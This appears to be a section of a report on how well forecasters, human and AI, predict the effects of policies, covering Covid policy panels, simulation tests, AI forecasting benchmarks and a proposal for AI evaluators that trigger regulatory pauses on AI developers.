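Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. This somewhat supports the growth models, which start from trends, although many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Time horizons have since grown faster, so extending the old trend would have underestimated AI progress.

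AI progress still surprises good forecasters. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it then solved one (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). Underestimating AI progress can also lead forecasters to underestimate how much a policy would reduce risk. Someone who thinks a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of appearing without a rule can't expect the rule to lower that chance by more than 5 percentage points, however well it would work.

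In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so policymakers can't yet use that record to tell whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### Two panels that agreed about Covid policies

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried to reward careful forecasts of effects that nobody will observe. They divided skilled forecasters into two teams that couldn't communicate, and paid each person according to how close their answers were to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, each person earns more by doing the same.

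They first tested this with 1,284 online participants on ten ordinary questions, on topics such as oil prices and Covid cases. People paid for matching a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid for matching the truth. Both groups did better than people whose pay didn't depend on accuracy.

In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid that year, and how many would die if the government immediately introduced each of 13 policies or bundles of policies. The two teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Together they expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, just over 40,000.

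Their median baseline forecast was 280,000 deaths, but the United States reported about 379,000, an error more than twice the largest policy effect they forecast. Their ranking of the policies could still be right. If the bundle had prevented the same share of deaths, about 14 percent, it would have saved about 54,000 lives instead of 40,000. Later studies also found that banning only large gatherings does little. The teams rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though most real orders were less strict than the one in the question.

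Agreement between the teams is not strong evidence that either was right, because both relied on the same epidemic models and news reports. The payments can't correct a shared error either. A forecaster who privately expected 380,000 deaths, but thought the other team would answer 280,000, would have lost money by being honest. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small. The method seems poorly suited to forecasting the pace of AI, because superforecasters and experts have erred in the same direction on it.

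### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers can properly check forecasts of effects against a randomised experiment, because it shows what happens to similar people with and without a treatment. In 2018 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope published a study in which 208 academics predicted how 15 incentives and messages would affect people's effort in a simple typing task. The average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Academics with higher rank or more citations were no more accurate than the others.

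Behaviour outside the laboratory has been harder to predict. In a 2021 study, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tested 54 programmes meant to get about 61,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Outside judges failed to predict which would work best.

Language models have predicted the results of survey experiments well. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which the model couldn't have seen in training, the correlation was 0.90. A high correlation means that the model put the effects in roughly the right order, but it could still have got their sizes wrong. The correlation would be 1 even if every prediction were exactly three times the real effect.

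Newer evidence from field experiments is much less encouraging. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested language models on two campaigns to encourage Covid vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. Released models and versions trained further on text misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the campaigns' effects varied erratically in size and direction. Models trained on quantitative data could reproduce the vaccination rates but still get the campaigns' effects wrong, an error that ordinary scoring can't detect.

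These experiments all measured how individuals reacted to something that happened to them. The effect of a cap on compute would depend on how a few companies and governments respond to one another over years, so forecasts of it are likely to be less accurate than forecasts about gym visits.

### Simulated worlds

In a simulated society, researchers can observe both what happened and what would have happened if something had been different. In 2017, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research arm of the American intelligence agencies, began a programme that used simulations in this way. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that analysts often conclude that they would have avoided a failure if they had worked differently, but that there was little research on how often such conclusions are right. Hundreds of people in the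 programme made predictions about complex simulations, including games of the strategy series Civilization. IARPA reports that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures.

Lee and colleagues used the same idea to test 24 language models. They ran eight games of Freeciv, a free version of Civilization, up to turn 60, then continued each game 1,000 times with different random events. They used the share of continuations in which an event happened as its true probability. The models read a report on the game, made forecasts, and then revised them after learning one fact about what happened later.

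When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times out of ten. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their revisions did not improve accuracy on average. Their mean excess Brier score after learning the fact was 0.119, whereas someone who knew the true probability beforehand and ignored the fact would have scored 0.015.

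In another test, Lee and colleagues simulated an epidemic among 5,000 people and asked how many would be infected if a quarter, half or nine tenths of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the final comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But even without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard textbook epidemic equations, which used only information in the report. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so they could probably do better.

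The vaccine test is the closest of these to a policy forecast, but it scored predictions of the number of infections with the vaccine in use, rather than the difference the vaccine made. It was also an easy case because the report stated how the disease spread and how well the vaccine worked, and nobody can give a forecaster equivalent numbers for how the Chinese government will respond to a chip licence.

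### AI forecasters and superforecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions nearly as well as the best human forecasters. In June 2026, Abaluck judged that the best language models matched the median member of the public but not proven superforecasters. A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark of real-world questions. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, combines forecasts from several models and uses another model to review their reasoning.

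Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares improving AI systems with people who last took part in 2024. The institute acknowledges this and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions resolved so far had the shortest horizons.

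In a contest run by Metaculus, people and AI systems compete in the same season, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. AI systems therefore seem to be close to parity with professionals on short-run questions, despite Good Judgment's objection.

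AI systems' forecasting skill doesn't yet extend to conditional questions. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year ago and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. One advantage of AI is that it can easily answer a separate question for every combination of confounders, though no study has measured how well this works.

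### Abaluck's proposal for a trigger

In Abaluck's proposal, AI models with inside access to developers' work would forecast disasters, and a high enough probability would trigger regulation. A government agency or its contractor would run several of these models inside secure systems. The models would release only probabilities and sealed explanations, so that they couldn't pass one developer's secrets to another. Each would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the developer went ahead with its plans.

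If the overall risk crossed a threshold, the developer would have to pause while people audited it. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed low for a fixed period. Many existing proposals call for action only after a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but Abaluck wants regulators to act before that. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold, except that a risk of extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action.

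The evaluators would first have to beat superforecasters or prediction markets on questions about events that happen more often. These questions could cover model release dates, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and how much a new model can speed up the training of older ones.

Success on common events wouldn't show that the evaluators can judge rare ones. Lee and colleagues asked models to forecast rare events in a simulated city. The events had an average probability of 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. If evaluators overestimated disasters as much, a threshold of 5 percent would cause constant false alarms. However, the researchers picked these events because they were rare, so any imperfect forecaster would tend to overestimate them. More capable models also overestimated them less.

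Models may also underestimate things that grow quickly. Outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 percent of the time in the long Freeciv forecasts and 82 percent of the time in forecasts of historical American measles outbreaks. If the forecasts were well calibrated, this would happen about 25 percent of the time. An evaluator with this fault might recognise a dangerous acceleration in AI research too late.

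The trigger would also prevent regulators from checking the forecasts that halt a company's work. Each forecast assumes that the developer goes ahead, so if a forecast of 15 percent causes a pause, nobody learns whether 15 percent was right. Regulators could check only the forecasts below the threshold.

Abaluck concedes that forecasting the effect of each regulatory response would be more useful, but the effect depends on the details of the regulation. A regulator could make such forecasts easier by specifying two or three responses in advance, such as a full pause or a ban on outside release, and having the evaluators forecast the risk under each.

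### Forecasts that change the outcome

Some developers would respond to the trigger by taking more care to stay below the threshold, which is what Abaluck wants. Others might hide information from the evaluators, which Abaluck would punish with large fines, suspended licences and criminal charges. In either case, the forecast would change the risk it was meant to measure, an effect called reflexivity.

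Suppose a disaster has a 30 percent chance without a law and a 5 percent chance with one. Suppose also that the chance of the law passing is twice the risk that forecasters publish. If they publish 30 percent, the law has a 60 percent chance and the real risk falls to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. The forecast was sound when they made it, but it now looks twice too high. The only published forecast f that matches the real risk satisfies

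f = 30% − 2f × 25%, so f = 20%

Forecasters who are paid for accuracy would therefore publish 20 percent. That forecast would lower the law's chance of passing from 60 to 40 percent, so rewarding accuracy would raise the real risk from 15 to 20 percent. Publishing the two conditional forecasts, 30 percent without the law and 5 percent with it, avoids this problem, as it did in the social distancing example.

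Forecasts that attract investment are harder to correct. A cap on compute would stop companies from spending much of that money on chips, so the investment would speed AI up more without a cap than with one, and the cap's true effect would be larger than forecast. If the investment instead sped AI up equally in both cases, both forecasts would predict slower progress than actually occurs, but the difference between them would be right.

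Forecasters could test whether publishing forecasts changes events by forecasting many similar questions, publishing a random half of the forecasts and sealing the rest until the questions resolve. If the published forecasts are less accurate, publication has probably changed events.

### Tests that researchers could run

A policy usually changes something measurable long before it changes the outcome people care about. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing indicators in advance that would make decision-makers reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks, or doing more than half of AI research. These are useful for testing a baseline forecast, but both might happen with or without a given policy. To test a forecast of a policy's effect, researchers need an indicator that should differ with and without the policy.

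Suppose governments halve the growth of compute. The growth models disagree about how far AI labour could make up for lost experiments, and so predict different growth in the time horizon of the best models:

| | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| A limit, with a fast-growing AI workforce | 2.3 times | 5.3 times |
| A limit, if only compute matters | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |

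If algorithms responded to the limit without a lag, the predictions would differ enough after a year for good measurements to distinguish them. Progress might also slow for unrelated reasons, so researchers should track what the limit would change first, such as the number of large experiments that developers run. Early indicators can expose a mistake quickly. For example, chip deliveries showed within a year that analysts had misjudged how China would respond to looser export controls.

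Forecasters should register their estimates for both branches, with their reasons and chosen indicators, before the government decides. Otherwise they can adjust their account of what would have happened to fit the result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told a conference in June that people are often poor at predicting events but very confident in the explanations they construct afterwards (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

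Forecasters could also be scored on how well they predict the result of a planned study. For instance, before several counties vote on data-centre moratoria, economists could publish their method for comparing the counties, and forecasters could predict the estimate. A forecaster who expects construction to move to neighbouring counties can allow for the bias this would cause. The scores would show who understands how developers react to local rules, but not who is right about a national rule.

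Regulators could create better evidence by introducing minor rules in stages. For example, if a new incident-reporting rule will eventually cover 40 companies, the regulator could pick 20 at random to start in January and have the rest start in July. Forecasters could then predict how the two groups would differ in June. With so few companies, the comparison would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Randomizing the order is much easier to defend than deciding at random whether to pass a law, because every company ends up under the same rule. But a staged rollout can't measure the effect of a cap on the whole industry, since companies that start later would react to what happens to the others.

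For the largest policies, researchers can only compare methods. If two methods have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is √((1 + ρ)/2) times that of either method. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 29 percent if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5 percent if their correlation is 0.8. Methods can also agree closely and still be wrong, as the two Covid teams were when they had the same large error in their baseline.

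Researchers could measure how often forecasting methods make the same mistakes by testing them on the same simulated worlds, in which AI companies compete under different rules. An expert panel, a growth model and an AI forecaster would each estimate the effect of a rule, and the researchers would then run the simulation with and without the rule to measure its actual effect. Although real companies might behave quite differently from simulated ones, a method that couldn't predict the effect of a rule in a simplified world would deserve little trust in the real one. If several methods made the same mistakes in the simulations, their agreement about the effect of a real treaty would be weaker evidence.
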